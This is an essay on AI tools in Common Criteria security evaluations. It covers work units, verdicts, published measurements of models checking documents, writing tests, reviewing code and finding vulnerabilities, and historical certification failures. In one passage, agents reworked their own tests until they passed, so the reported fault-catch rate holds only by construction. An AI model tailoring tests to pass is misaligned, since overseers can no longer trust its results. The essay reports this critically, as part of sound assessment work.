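# AI-Assisted Security Evaluation under the Common Criteria: Validation, Human Supervision and Accountability

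## How a Common Criteria evaluation leads to a certificate

The Common Criteria (CC), formally ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for stating what security an IT product offers and having that claim independently examined. A developer hires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that other countries recognise. In *SoK*, a survey of evaluation failures, Patel (2026), a former laboratory evaluator, reports that US national security systems are restricted to products with such certificates, and that an evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

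Much of that time goes into reading, comparing, testing and writing, and laboratories have begun to use AI tools for parts of this work. Whether the results can support a certificate depends on the purpose of each evaluation step. The easiest way to see these purposes is to follow a single product through an evaluation.

### The router and the parties around it

Suppose a developer wants to sell its router to governments. It first writes a Security Target (ST), which states the router's security claims and defines the Target of Evaluation (TOE), the part of the product to be evaluated. The TOE might include the router's firmware and its encrypted management channel. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", which the evaluation takes as given. The developer has some freedom in setting this boundary, and its choice can leave important security functions unevaluated. For example,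 it can state in the ST that a corporate directory handles administrators' logins. Authentication then becomes, as Patel points out, an assumption that nobody evaluates.

The ST contains two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements describe what the router must do, such as refusing a connection when the other side presents an invalid certificate. Assurance requirements cover the evidence the developer supplies and the work the evaluator does with it. For many product categories, including network devices, a Protection Profile (PP) already sets out a common list of requirements to which an ST can claim conformance, so the developer does not have to write them all from scratch.

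The Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), the companion standard to the Common Criteria that sets the minimum actions an evaluator must perform, defines the roles in an evaluation. A sponsor commissions the evaluation and ensures that the laboratory receives the evidence. A developer builds the product and normally writes the evidence, and an evaluator performs the work and assigns the verdicts. An "evaluation authority", in practice the certification body, monitors the evaluation and issues the certificate. Separate entities must fill these roles, except that one company may be both sponsor and developer, as the router's maker is. The developer still chooses and pays the laboratory, which is an obvious weakness in this separation.

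An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory (called an ITSEF in Europe and a CCTL in the United States) and the certification body are competent and impartial. It does not examine the router.

### Work units and verdicts

The assurance requirements fall into classes, six of which concern the router.

| Class | Subject | What the evaluator works on |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | Security Target | Whether the claims are complete, consistent and faithful to any PP they cite |
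| ADV | Development | Descriptions of the router's interfaces and internal design; in deeper evaluations, source code |
| AGD | Guidance | Whether an administrator who follows the manuals can set the router up securely |
| ALC | Life cycle | Version control, delivery, security of the development site, handling of flaws |
| ATE | Tests | The developer's tests, and further tests of the evaluator's own |
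| AVA | Vulnerability assessment | The search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |

The CEM breaks each class down into work units, the smallest steps of an evaluation. For instance, ATE_IND.2-7 is the seventh work unit for the second component of independent testing (IND), a family within the tests class. In this work unit, the laboratory documents the tests it has devised itself.

The evaluator uses the ST, the functional specification (the developer's description of the router's interfaces) and the design description to plan a test for each selected interface. The plan covers the approach, where to send input and observe the response, what conditions must hold beforehand, and any special equipment needed. To test the claim about invalid certificates, the evaluator might build a chain of certificates with a broken link, present it to the router, and watch the network traffic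 to see whether the router rejects it for the right reason. Patel describes this as ordinary bench work. The evaluator writes test documents that trace each test to its interface and give enough detail to make the tests reproducible. In the work units that follow, the evaluator runs the tests, records the set-up and the expected and actual results so that a second evaluator could repeat them, compares the results, and summarises the testing effort for the certification body.

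Two verbs in the CEM have fixed meanings that are directly relevant to automation. The CEM defines "check" as reaching a verdict by simple comparison, which requires no evaluator expertise, and "examine" as reaching a verdict by analysis that uses such expertise. For example, an evaluator checks that a PP's introduction contains an overview of the product type, but examines whether the router under test matches the configuration in the ST.

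I doubt this cleanly separates work for machines from work for people.

In ATE_IND.2-10, the evaluator checks that the actual test results match the expected ones. If they differ, either the router or the test documentation may be at fault. Under the CEM, the evaluator then decides on any corrections and repeat tests and justifies the decision. The evaluator also uses judgement earlier, when selecting the interfaces to test. The CEM gives a non-exhaustive list of factors to weigh, such as security relevance, complexity and novelty.

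Evaluators assign verdicts to the requirements of the CC, not to the work units. A verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, and every verdict starts as inconclusive. To assign a pass, the evaluator must have completed the work units, must be able to understand the evidence fully, and must have found the requirement met and the evidence free of obvious inconsistencies. An unmet requirement, incoherent evidence or an obvious contradiction means a fail. "Obvious" covers only what the evaluator comes across while doing the work, so the evaluator need not compare every document with every other each time. A tool that can read the whole file at once might therefore find more than the methodology requires. The overall verdict is a pass only if every constituent verdict is a pass, so one failed element is enough to fail the router.

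After a fail, the work usually goes back to the developer. The evaluator must write an observation report giving the problem, its severity, the organisation that must resolve it and a recommended timetable. The developer may then correct the firmware or amend the ST, and the evaluator returns to the affected work.

### The technical report and the decision

At the end of the evaluation, the laboratory delivers its Evaluation Technical Report (ETR) to the certification body. The ETR gives a verdict for each assurance component, with a rationale showing how the evidence does or does not meet the criteria. It also identifies every item of evidence by title and version, lists the observation reports with their status, and names the methods, techniques, tools and standards that the evaluator used. This last requirement is broad enough to cover an AI tool, although the CEM's list has no special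 provision for one.

The certifiers use the ETR to confirm that the laboratory worked to the required standard. Under the CEM, a scheme can request information beyond what the report contains, and the evaluators have to demonstrate their technical competence to the certification body, which may include showing that they understood the developer's evidence. If the certification body confirms the overall verdict, it issues the certificate and publishes a certification report alongside the ST. It does not publish the ETR, so a buyer sees the claims and the outcome but little of the reasoning that connects them.

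### Assurance levels and exact conformance

The depth of an evaluation depends on which of two models it follows. The older model grades evaluations by Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, and each level is a package of assurance requirements. A sponsor can choose a level and add requirements to it. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a certification body's public list, includes office printers at "EAL2 augmented with ALC_FLR.2", meaning EAL2 plus a requirement on how the developer handles flaws. It also includes an authentication product at an augmented EAL3 that claims no Protection Profile. A level therefore describes the rigour of the evaluation but does not specify which security functions the laboratory evaluated.

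The United States has replaced these levels with exact conformance. Evaluators assess every product in a category against the same PP, and its ST may claim no more and no less than the PP allows. The maker of our router could not leave out a mandatory function or earn credit for an extra one.

Exact conformance usually comes with evaluation activities, which adapt the general work units to one technology. Part 4 of the standard (Common Criteria, 2022) sets out how technical communities derive them. For a single functional requirement, the activities can prescribe what the evaluator looks for in the ST and the manuals, and which tests to run, with pass and fail criteria where necessary. An ST cannot add, change or remove any of these activities. This makes results easier to compare and leaves evaluators less room to differ. Evaluation activities also seem better suited to automation than the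 general work units, but somebody still has to decide whether a given manual or test result satisfies them.

The CCRA, the arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates, uses CC:2022 and CEM:2022, both from November 2022. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists them together with errata that evaluators must apply. Newer texts came out in May 2026: ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of Part 1, and CEN's volume of the same title (2026), the European edition of the methodology ISO/IEC 18045. The changes to Part 1 are modest, mainly revised terminology, adjusted rules for conformance claims and modular profiles, and corrections. A new ISO edition does not by itself change the basis of a certification, and in August 2026 Combitech still listed CC:2022 for products under evaluation.

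Some evaluations still use the previous version, 3.1. CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) allowed exact-conformance evaluations to start under version 3.1 until the end of 2025, and Canada later extended that period for protection profiles whose replacements were late.

### Europe's scheme and international recognition

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EUCC, an EU certification scheme based on the CC. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and the applicant must justify the choice by the risk of the product's intended use. The levels correspond to components of the vulnerability assessment family, AVA_VAN, which are numbered 1 to 5. For "high", laboratories and certification bodies need authorisation as well as accreditation, and the laboratory must show that it can determine a product's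 resistance to skilled attackers. The scheme does not allow self-assessment at either level. The CCRA, which extends beyond Europe, had 36 participating countries in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates and others only accept them. The United Kingdom moved to the second group in 2019 after concluding that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to its wider cybersecurity.

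### What the certificate claims

The router's certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the router, in this configuration, against the requirements in its ST and according to the CEM, and that a certification body reviewed the work. It does not mean that the router is free of vulnerabilities, and it does not cover functions outside the TOE, other configurations or the next software release. The Canadian certification body also states on the Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* page that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

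These limits can matter quickly. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre announced on the same page that a critical vulnerability affected certified Cisco cEdge routers, and advised users to install a newer software version, which had no CC certification. Operators had to choose between certified software with a known critical flaw and repaired software without certification. The advice to update was surely right. The flaw alone does not prove that the laboratory did poor work, because an evaluation looks for vulnerabilities within set limits of scope and effort.

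In the introduction to the 2026 edition, ISO/IEC caution that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the security properties evaluated and the methods used. AI tools are part of those methods, so if a laboratory relies on one to find contradictions in the router's design documents, the value of the verdict depends partly on how well the tool finds them.

### AI as a tool and AI in the product

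That situation is easily confused with the evaluation of products that contain AI. Two standards on such evaluations are in preparation. ISO/IEC 26160, a project in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* series, will provide notes on applying the assurance requirements and work units to AI functions. The project is also considering new functional requirements for them. A working group has prepared a draft.

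ISO/IEC 25959 deals with attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack requires. Under the scope defined by ISO/IEC, it will provide a rating table for deep-learning image recognition, such as face recognition, though other fields may use it. The work may extend further, since ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk by one of the project's editors, also mentions threats to large language models and AI agents.

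ISO/IEC 26160 would cover a router with a built-in AI intrusion detector even if people did the whole evaluation by hand, while a conventional router falls outside both projects even if the laboratory uses a language model throughout. At its Rome workshop in September 2026, the CC Users Forum scheduled two sessions on applying AI to CC work and a separate one on CC evaluations of AI (CCUF, 2026).

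For a laboratory that uses AI as a tool, the difficulty is determining which steps from the Security Target to the certificate depend on human judgement, and what could replace that judgement. In these steps, people choose which interfaces to test, decide whether a design description is adequate, interpret unexpected results and judge whether the Evaluation Technical Report supports its verdicts.

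## Which evaluation tasks AI performs, and how well

A language model, a program that generates text in response to written instructions, can do parts of an evaluation or prepare them for a person. The table lists six such tasks for a product like the router, starting with the one that needs the least judgement.

| Task | Input | What the tool does | Output | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting report text | Evaluator's notes, verdicts, test records | Fills in a report template | Draft chapters of the ETR | Evaluator |
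| Checking documents for consistency | ST, PP, manuals, design descriptions | Compares related passages | Possible gaps and contradictions, with citations | Evaluator, or developer before submission |
| Mapping claims to interfaces | ST and functional specification | Links each requirement to the interfaces that enforce it | Traceability table | Evaluator planning the tests |
| Generating and running tests | Requirement, interface description, test set-up | Writes scripts, runs them, logs the responses | Scripts and logs | Evaluator |
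| Reviewing source code | Code, design description, relevant standard | Looks for departures from the design or standard | Suspected defects and their location | Evaluator or developer |
| Searching for vulnerabilities | Product, public vulnerability reports, sometimes code | Generates possible attacks and tries them | Candidate vulnerabilities, sometimes working exploits | Evaluator doing penetration tests |

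The order is approximate because drafting includes both writing up a finished test, which takes little judgement, and writing the rationale for a verdict, which takes a lot.

Laboratories have said very little publicly about how well AI performs these tasks. Marc Le Guin, head of the evaluation body at the German laboratory TÜViT, was due to speak on the subject at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 30 September 2026. The abstract, ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), describes a talk covering the laboratory's own successes and failures with AI tools and its approach to managing risk and keeping results reproducible, but it contains no examples or figures.

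The ICCC programme also listed talks by Lee Yang Peng of DACTA on locally run language models for certification work, Ashit Vora of Autonomi on AI in product compliance, and Bishakha Banerjee of Broadcom on continuous compliance. A year earlier, ICCC (2025) had one AI session with three talks, one of them on AI-driven compliance. Interest has grown, but talk titles are not evidence of performance, so most of the measurements below come from neighbouring fields, such as German security audits and Korean cryptographic validation.

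### How a typical tool works

The framework that an AI tool fills in already exists as ordinary software. Without AI, Abstractions Lab's *Common Criteria Toolbox* loads the standard from its official data files and generates a checklist of work units for the chosen assurance components. Each work unit has a field for evidence and, unlike in the CEM, its own verdict. Evaluators can split a work unit into smaller items, and the software turns the completed checklist into parts of an ETR.

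In an AI tool, a model proposes the evidence and the verdict. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) describes the closest published match, a system built for IT-Grundschutz. IT-Grundschutz is a method for securing whole organisations, maintained by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The system converts the standard and the company's documents into a searchable store. It then searches the store both by similarity of meaning, which works even when the wording differs, and by keyword, which works better for requirement numbers and technical terms.

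For each requirement, the system retrieves the passages that seem relevant and passes them to the model, which answers "Yes", "Partially", "No" or "Dispensable" and writes a justification linked to a passage. The system then collects the answers into a report. In a Common Criteria version, the requirement would be a work unit, the documents would be the ST and the developer's evidence, and the answer would be a draft verdict. *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification* (Muth and Margraf, 2025) describes an earlier design that also has a coordinating model, which checks the other models' inputs and outputs, and keeps a human certifier in the loop.

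Working this way keeps each question small and gives the evaluator a citation to look up. But the model receives only the passages that the search returns. It can detect a contradiction between the router's manual and design description only if it receives both relevant passages at once.

*A Two-Stage LLM System for Automated Compliance Checking* (Ahola, Ginzboorg and colleagues, 2026), a poster from Aalto University, NTNU and the lift manufacturer KONE, describes a variant in which a fixed rule makes the final decision instead of the model. The team turned the requirements of an industrial security standard, IEC 62443-4-2, into checklists. A model labels each checklist item against the evidence, and the rule computes the result from the labels. The team tested this with GPT-5 mini on two devices that were already certified. The labels agreed across runs 99% of the time, which is encouraging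 for reproducibility but does not show whether they were correct. The results also tended to be stricter than those of human auditors, and the poster does not establish whether the tool raised groundless objections or the auditors were lenient.

### Drafting text and checking documents

One published tool for drafting Common Criteria text helps developers rather than laboratories. Atmaja and Chen (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Model for Common Criteria Security Document Generation*, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to write the justifications for security objectives in a Security Target. They drew 692 items from Protection Profiles, trained the model on 70% of them and kept the rest for evaluation. When GPT-4 compared the adapted model's text with GPT-3.5's, it rated the adapted model's better 25 times and GPT-3.5's better seven times, with 18 ties. All three models are long out of date, and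 repeating the test with newer ones would not show whether the text is correct, because it only compares one text with another.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) had two of its authors score security reports that models had written about case studies, on points such as the architecture overview and the identification of threats. GPT-5 mini met all the criteria, while open-source models mostly fell short of the minimum. Current models can evidently produce a complete and well-organised security report. An ETR must also match what the evaluator did, which the study could not test because case studies have no test logs to check a report against.

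In published tests, AI has done much worse at checking documents against requirements. Muth and Margraf tested models on the BSI's material for RecPlast, a fictional manufacturer. The material includes a full set of security documents and expert answers for 3,497 requirements. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the expert answer for 32% of the requirements, GPT-4o mini for 21% and gpt-oss-120b for 19%. Always answering "Yes" would have scored 82%, because that is the expert answer for 2,854 of the requirements.

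GPT-4.1 answered "No" 1,634 times, compared with 97 in the reference, so most of the defects it reported were false alarms. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could not distinguish a document that mentions a safeguard from one that proves it was implemented. Gaps in the documents may also have contributed, because a company can meet a requirement without writing down the proof. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the 97 unmet requirements a model overlooked, which is the number that matters most for a certificate.

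The study used small or older models. Stronger ones would probably do better than 32%, but how much better is unknown. The study also did not test how well models compare a Security Target, its Protection Profile and the manuals, a task that takes up much of a laboratory's time.

### Mapping claims to interfaces

To plan the router's tests, an evaluator needs to know which interfaces enforce each claim. The RecPlast study includes two comparable tasks. In one, the models had to extract dependencies from the company's documents, such as an application running on a particular server. The reference lists 881 dependencies. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 70% of them, but only 44% of the dependencies it proposed were correct. GPT-4o mini found only 36%, but 69% of its proposals were correct. The models often proposed dependencies that are common in IT, such as one between a web server and a certain type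 of database, but that the documents did not support.

The other task was to assign sets of BSI requirements to the company's components. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 102 of the 137 correct assignments and added 162 wrong ones. GPT-4.1, the best model at judging requirements, covered only 16 of the 84 components, so a laboratory cannot assume that a model good at one evaluation task will be good at another.

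An evaluator can quickly reject a superfluous link, but an interface missing from the map may never be tested. Similarly, an auditor whom Muth and Margraf interviewed welcomed extra suggestions for inventories because people tend to overlook items such as internet-connected vacuum cleaners. This argument holds only if someone still checks for anything the tool left out.

### Generating and running tests

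Conventional tools can do much of this work without AI. *CERTIoT-6G* (2026) cites a study by Kaksonen and colleagues of ETSI TS 103 701, a European test specification for consumer devices. Basic network tools could automate 52% of the specification's 56 test units on network attacks, and advanced tools up to 70%. Laboratories should compare a model with these tools as well as with manual work. For network devices like the router, the supporting document from Common Criteria (2025) lists evaluation activities for each requirement, which a tool can use as a starting point.

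A model can write tests where none exist. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, Kozyreva and Hoque (2026) tried this on a widely used format for RSA signatures, which a router may have to verify when it checks a certificate. They wrote the format's rules by hand, and a program altered them in 1,500 ways, for example by swapping two fields or removing a length constraint. For each altered version, the small model GPT-5-nano wrote a script that produced 20 test inputs. The researchers ran all 30,000 inputs against 48 cryptographic libraries and compared the responses with those of a formally verified reference.

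The inputs reproduced 10 of 13 known classes of violation, including all five that could allow forged signatures, and revealed one new discrepancy. Although 99.8% of the scripts ran, only 17.5% faithfully implemented the altered rules.

This is tolerable in bug hunting, where an unintended input can still expose a fault, but it is a serious problem in independent testing under the CEM, where the evaluator's test documents have to match what the tests do. If the script for the broken certificate chain sends a different certificate, the log shows a successful test of the broken chain even though nobody tested it.

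Tests that work as intended can still leave large gaps. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) adapted a post-quantum cryptographic design to a new hardware card and wrote the design, the tests and the reviews. To measure what the tests missed, the researchers used a program to make 399 small random changes to three hardware modules. The existing tests caught 76% of them. Some of the undetected changes had no effect on behaviour, so the detection rate for real faults was between 80% and 93%.

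The surviving changes showed where the tests had gaps, and an agent wrote five new tests for those gaps in under two hours. Two of them raised the catch rate for the weakest module from 48% to 74% on a fresh set of changes. The agent was good at closing gaps once a measurement had identified them. By contrast, the tests for the project's software libraries had caught all 402 faults that agents had devised for them, but only because the workflow required agents to rework each test until it succeeded.

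### Reviewing source code

An AI code review can follow much the same steps as a manual one. *CryptoScope* (2025) describes a tool for cryptographic code in which the model summarises what the code does, then compares it with manually prepared reference documents for 42 common algorithms. These documents cover logic, parameter limits and security assumptions. For non-standardised algorithms, the prompt breaks the review into specific checks, such as whether the code validates its input and handles errors safely.

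Other tools use fixed rules to find violations. *AI-based KCMVP Pre-certification System* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one for developers who want to check a cryptographic module before submitting it to Korea's national validation programme. More than 170 rules flag possible violations, a search attaches the relevant guideline, and a model decides which flags to drop. On code for the Korean cipher LEA, the system found all 128 known cases. The rules produced that result, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle flaws that no rule covers. The model correctly removed only 9 of 46 false alarms, but it discarded no real defects in this small sample.

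How much code the model reviews at once can greatly affect how reliably it catches flaws. Using a single model and a protocol fixed in advance, Park and colleagues replayed flaws from their project that the standard known-answer tests could not reveal. When the model reviewed the whole design without direction, it caught one flaw in the signature verifier in three of six sessions and another in one of six. When it reviewed one module at a time, it caught every known flaw in all 54 sessions.

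The researchers also planted flaws in the part of the design that keeps secret keys inside the device, and even the narrow review detected these in only 3 of 20 sessions. The other results are therefore less encouraging than they look for tools that work through an evaluation one work unit at a time. Agents had originally discovered several of the project's flaws, so the replay may have been easier than a search for new ones. Formal checks, in which a program tests mathematically whether a stated property always holds, flagged every planted flaw, although the team had added one of those checks for the replay. For a property as precise as "the key never leaves the device", Park and colleagues make a strong case for using formal checks rather than a model's review.

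### Searching for vulnerabilities

AI has advanced most visibly in this last task, but the results are also the hardest to apply to a certificate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes finding a vulnerability (locating a weakness in the software) from exploiting it (working out how to use a known weakness to do something unauthorised).

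Claude Mythos Preview showed a clear gain in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on exercises in breaking into prepared systems and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one of these simulations, according to Epoch AI, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed each time.

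How well AI finds vulnerabilities was less certain. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

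Epoch AI does credit the model with fewer false alarms overall, partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. This may be the most useful advance for a laboratory, because a second evaluator can rerun a working exploit against the router without having to trust the model's reasoning.

Epoch AI also noted in June that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code could still distinguish between the best models. Researchers have since published several new tests. *CWE-bench* (2026) inserts vulnerabilities into real open-source projects and asks agents to find and repair them without hints. Among eleven frontier agents, none was best across all programming languages or types of weakness. Agents with similar scores on a first attempt differed widely in cost and in how much they improved with further attempts, so a laboratory that runs an agent once may learn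 little about what a second run would find.

*MobileCybench* (2026) comes closer to the logic of a Common Criteria evaluation. It uses 495 probes for 13 Android apps, each of which detects when an agent has violated a particular security property. Five agents triggered the probes at a rate of 28.8% without the source code and 32.8% with it. An untriggered probe is not necessarily a miss, since the property may hold. The work also found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which maintainers have confirmed.

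That ambiguity affects every search that finds nothing. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that nobody knows the full set of vulnerabilities in a codebase, so a score against a list of known ones gives a biased estimate of the share an agent finds. It also cites a flaw in the media library FFmpeg that survived for sixteen years before an AI agent found it, even though automated testing tools had executed the affected line more than five million times. Such discoveries show that a tool can find deep flaws, but not how many it misses.

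If an agent breaks into a router with an attack that falls within the evaluation's scope and assumed attacker strength, the evaluator has solid grounds for a fail. If the agent finds nothing, the evaluator has weaker grounds for a pass and must still complete the prescribed work. For network devices, the supporting document specifies which sources of vulnerability information to search, how to analyse the findings and how to report them. An agent that explores freely might find a serious flaw without completing those searches.

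The results also cover only some kinds of product. Smartcards account for 32% of all Common Criteria certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). Attacks on them often exploit side channels, such as variations in power consumption that leak a secret key. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied language models for side-channel analysis. An agent's record on web servers or Android apps is weak evidence of what it would find on a chip in a measurement laboratory.

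## How evaluation results go wrong, with and without AI

An AI tool that misses a flaw makes an evaluation worse only if an evaluator would otherwise have found that flaw. AI tools should therefore be compared with what laboratories achieve now, and the laboratories' record is mixed. Researchers have broken several products that laboratories had passed, some at high assurance levels, though the evaluation was not equally to blame in every case.

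### Four flaws that evaluations did not stop

The clearest example of an evaluation missing a flaw involves a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores a computer's cryptographic keys and signs data with them. STMicroelectronics held an EAL4+ certificate for one, under a Protection Profile that requires resistance to side-channel attacks, including those that measure timing. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long the chip took to produce signatures. Each signature uses a new secret number, and the chip finished slightly sooner when that number began with zeros. The researchers collected about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes and computed the private key from the 35 fastest. They needed administrator rights on the computer, but a TPM is supposed to protect its keys even from someone who controls the operating system. The evaluation should have caught the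 flaw, because the profile covered timing attacks and the measurement needed only an ordinary computer.

Moghimi and colleagues count it as the second time that the Common Criteria process had failed to deliver the expected security. The earlier failure was ROCA, a weakness in how a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys. The secret primes had a special structure, which let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. It is hard to say whether a laboratory should have noticed. Patel describes ROCA as sophisticated cryptanalysis that got past an assessment against highly capable attackers, which suggests that few evaluators would have found it. But Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs* that the public keys had statistical properties that revealed which devices were affected. A laboratory with a reason to examine a large batch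 of generated keys might have seen something odd.

Minerva was another timing leak in signatures, but the problem lay in the scope of the evaluations. CRoCS's *Minerva*, a disclosure page from a research group at Masaryk University, reports that 2,100 signatures and about half an hour were enough to recover the key from an Athena IDProtect smartcard. The card's certificate excluded this signature function from the security requirements. The function came from a separately certified toolbox that offered a secure version and a fast one. The toolbox's Security Target stated that the fast version had no protection against power analysis and "must not be used for secure data", but the card used it anyway. Each evaluation may have been correct within its scope, even though the buyer got a card that leaked its key.

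The case that critics cite most often is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their PIN, although it was not a Common Criteria certification. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined the terminal, whose Protection Profile required it to resist the addition of PIN-tapping devices. A compartment at the back gave access to the circuit board, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment wall reached the line that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. Fitting the tap took minutes and left no external marks. The researchers repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme.

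No certification body had reviewed this terminal, although Patel calls it certified. APACS, the UK banks' trade association, approved it based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. Drimer and colleagues suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirement, in which case the laboratory should have failed this one. The case is good evidence of how laboratory work can go wrong when no certifier checks it, but much weaker evidence about certification.

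### How often certified products turn out to be vulnerable

Famous cases don't show how often certified products have known vulnerabilities. To estimate this, Janovsky and colleagues built software that matches public certification documents with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7%).

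These figures are rough and probably too low, because many flaws never get a database entry. The smartcard industry hardly uses the database, so the researchers left smartcards out of most of their analysis. Other errors could make the figures too high. The software counts flaws anywhere in a product, including parts outside the TOE, and 11% of the product matches in a manually checked sample were wrong.

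About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. Laboratories did not necessarily miss all of these, because some may have been outside the evaluated part of the product or may have taken more effort to find than the evaluation allowed for. The other 41% were already public when the certificate was issued. Many of the products concerned may have contained a fix, but at least one did not. Its vendor used a maintenance update, three years after certification, to repair three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued. Searching public sources for known flaws is a routine part of vulnerability assessment, so it seems the laboratory should have found these three.

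Stricter evaluation seems to have some value. For six of the nine families of assurance requirements that Janovsky and colleagues could analyse, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, products held to higher requirements had less severe vulnerabilities. The rank correlations lie between −0.24 and −0.35, which the researchers call strong, though most statisticians would call them modest. The link with the number of vulnerabilities was very weak. These results do not prove that evaluation made the products safer, because developers who seek higher levels may simply be more careful. But they are a reason not to assume that current evaluations are worthless and that an AI tool could not make them worse.

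### Failures inside the evaluation

Vulnerability databases cannot show which step of an evaluation failed. Patel takes the laboratory's perspective, sorting recurring failures into nine classes and linking each to the work units where evaluators encounter it.

| Class | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Scope of the Security Target | The boundary takes in components for which nobody can supply evidence, or leaves out what buyers rely on |
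| Conformance to the Protection Profile | The product lacks a mandatory function, such as local storage of audit records |
| Claimed behaviour | The ST lists twelve cipher suites and the device offers nine |
| Assurance evidence | The developer's version records do not connect to the firmware that the laboratory received |
| Cryptography | The claims depend on a library or a source of randomness that the developer did not build and cannot document |
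| Test coverage | Testing gets thinner where the product is hard to test, for example when it has to start the connection itself |
| Vulnerability analysis | The search covers known flaws in named components and misses a library that nobody disclosed |
| Guidance | The manuals do not lead to the evaluated configuration, or a reboot undoes it |
| After certification | Patches and changed settings move the product away from what the laboratory examined |

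Patel traces seven of the nine failures to decisions that the developer controls, mostly before the laboratory starts work. For the other two, vulnerability analysis and what happens after certification, he blames the evaluation model. Many of the failures waste time and money without producing a wrong certificate, because the laboratory notices the problem and sends the documents back. Weak test coverage and shallow vulnerability analysis are more dangerous, because the laboratory can do everything the scheme requires in both areas and still pass a product with a serious flaw.

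He observes that when a router accepts a correct password, the network capture shows a working session, but when it rejects a wrong one over an encrypted channel, the capture shows only that the connection closed. The evaluator therefore has to establish in the notes that the router refused because the password was wrong. This matters for any tool that reads test logs, because a model can't determine the reason from the capture alone.

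Patel acknowledges the taxonomy's limits. It draws on public documents and on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory under the US scheme between 2019 and 2021. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from his work. He gives no frequencies, so a laboratory can use the taxonomy to decide where to look for errors, but not to determine what error rate an AI tool would have to beat.

### The developer's choice of laboratory

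Some failures come from financial incentives more than from a lack of skill. Anderson and Fuloria explain in *Certification and Evaluation* that buyers rely on certificates because they cannot judge a product's security themselves, while the developer who pays for the certificate wants an easy evaluation. Laboratories that compete for developers' business then have a reason to lower their standards. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report in *How Certification Systems Fail* that stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

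Governments are supposed to counter this pressure, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving. The British government considered the French proposals insecure. The French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited its own industry and got an English laboratory to evaluate it. Challenging the result would have damaged confidence in Britain's own laboratories, so the British government let it stand.

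The main safeguard is the certification body. GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, told Drimer and colleagues that its direct involvement in each evaluation counteracts a race to the bottom. Murdoch and colleagues were not convinced, partly because they knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. That could mean that regulators are too timid, or that they correct laboratories by milder means. The critics have documented individual cases but not how often laboratories are lenient with clients. I still find the incentive argument persuasive, mainly because an evaluator who is behind schedule can weaken an evaluation without being dishonest, just by stopping the search for flaws a little earlier.

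AI could make this worse. A laboratory that charges a fixed price benefits from any working time the tool saves, and a tool that reports few problems saves the most time.

### How AI errors affect a verdict

A model's mistakes matter to a certificate only through their effect on a verdict. Some lead to a wrong fail verdict, some to a wrong pass, and some leave a correct verdict without proper support.

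A model may invent evidence by citing a passage, an interface or a test result that does not exist. In the RecPlast test, for example, more than half of the dependencies that Claude 4.5 Haiku proposed were not in the reference answers. A pass that rests on invented evidence has no basis, even if the product is sound. Inventions are usually the easiest errors to catch, because the evaluator can look for the cited passage. Citations of real passages that do not support the claim take longer to catch.

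Omissions are hard to detect because they give the reader no statement to check. A reader of GPT-4.1's RecPlast assignments would have to know the company's components already to notice how many the model had skipped. If a tool leaves the router's second management interface out of its map, every test in the resulting plan can pass while that interface goes untested.

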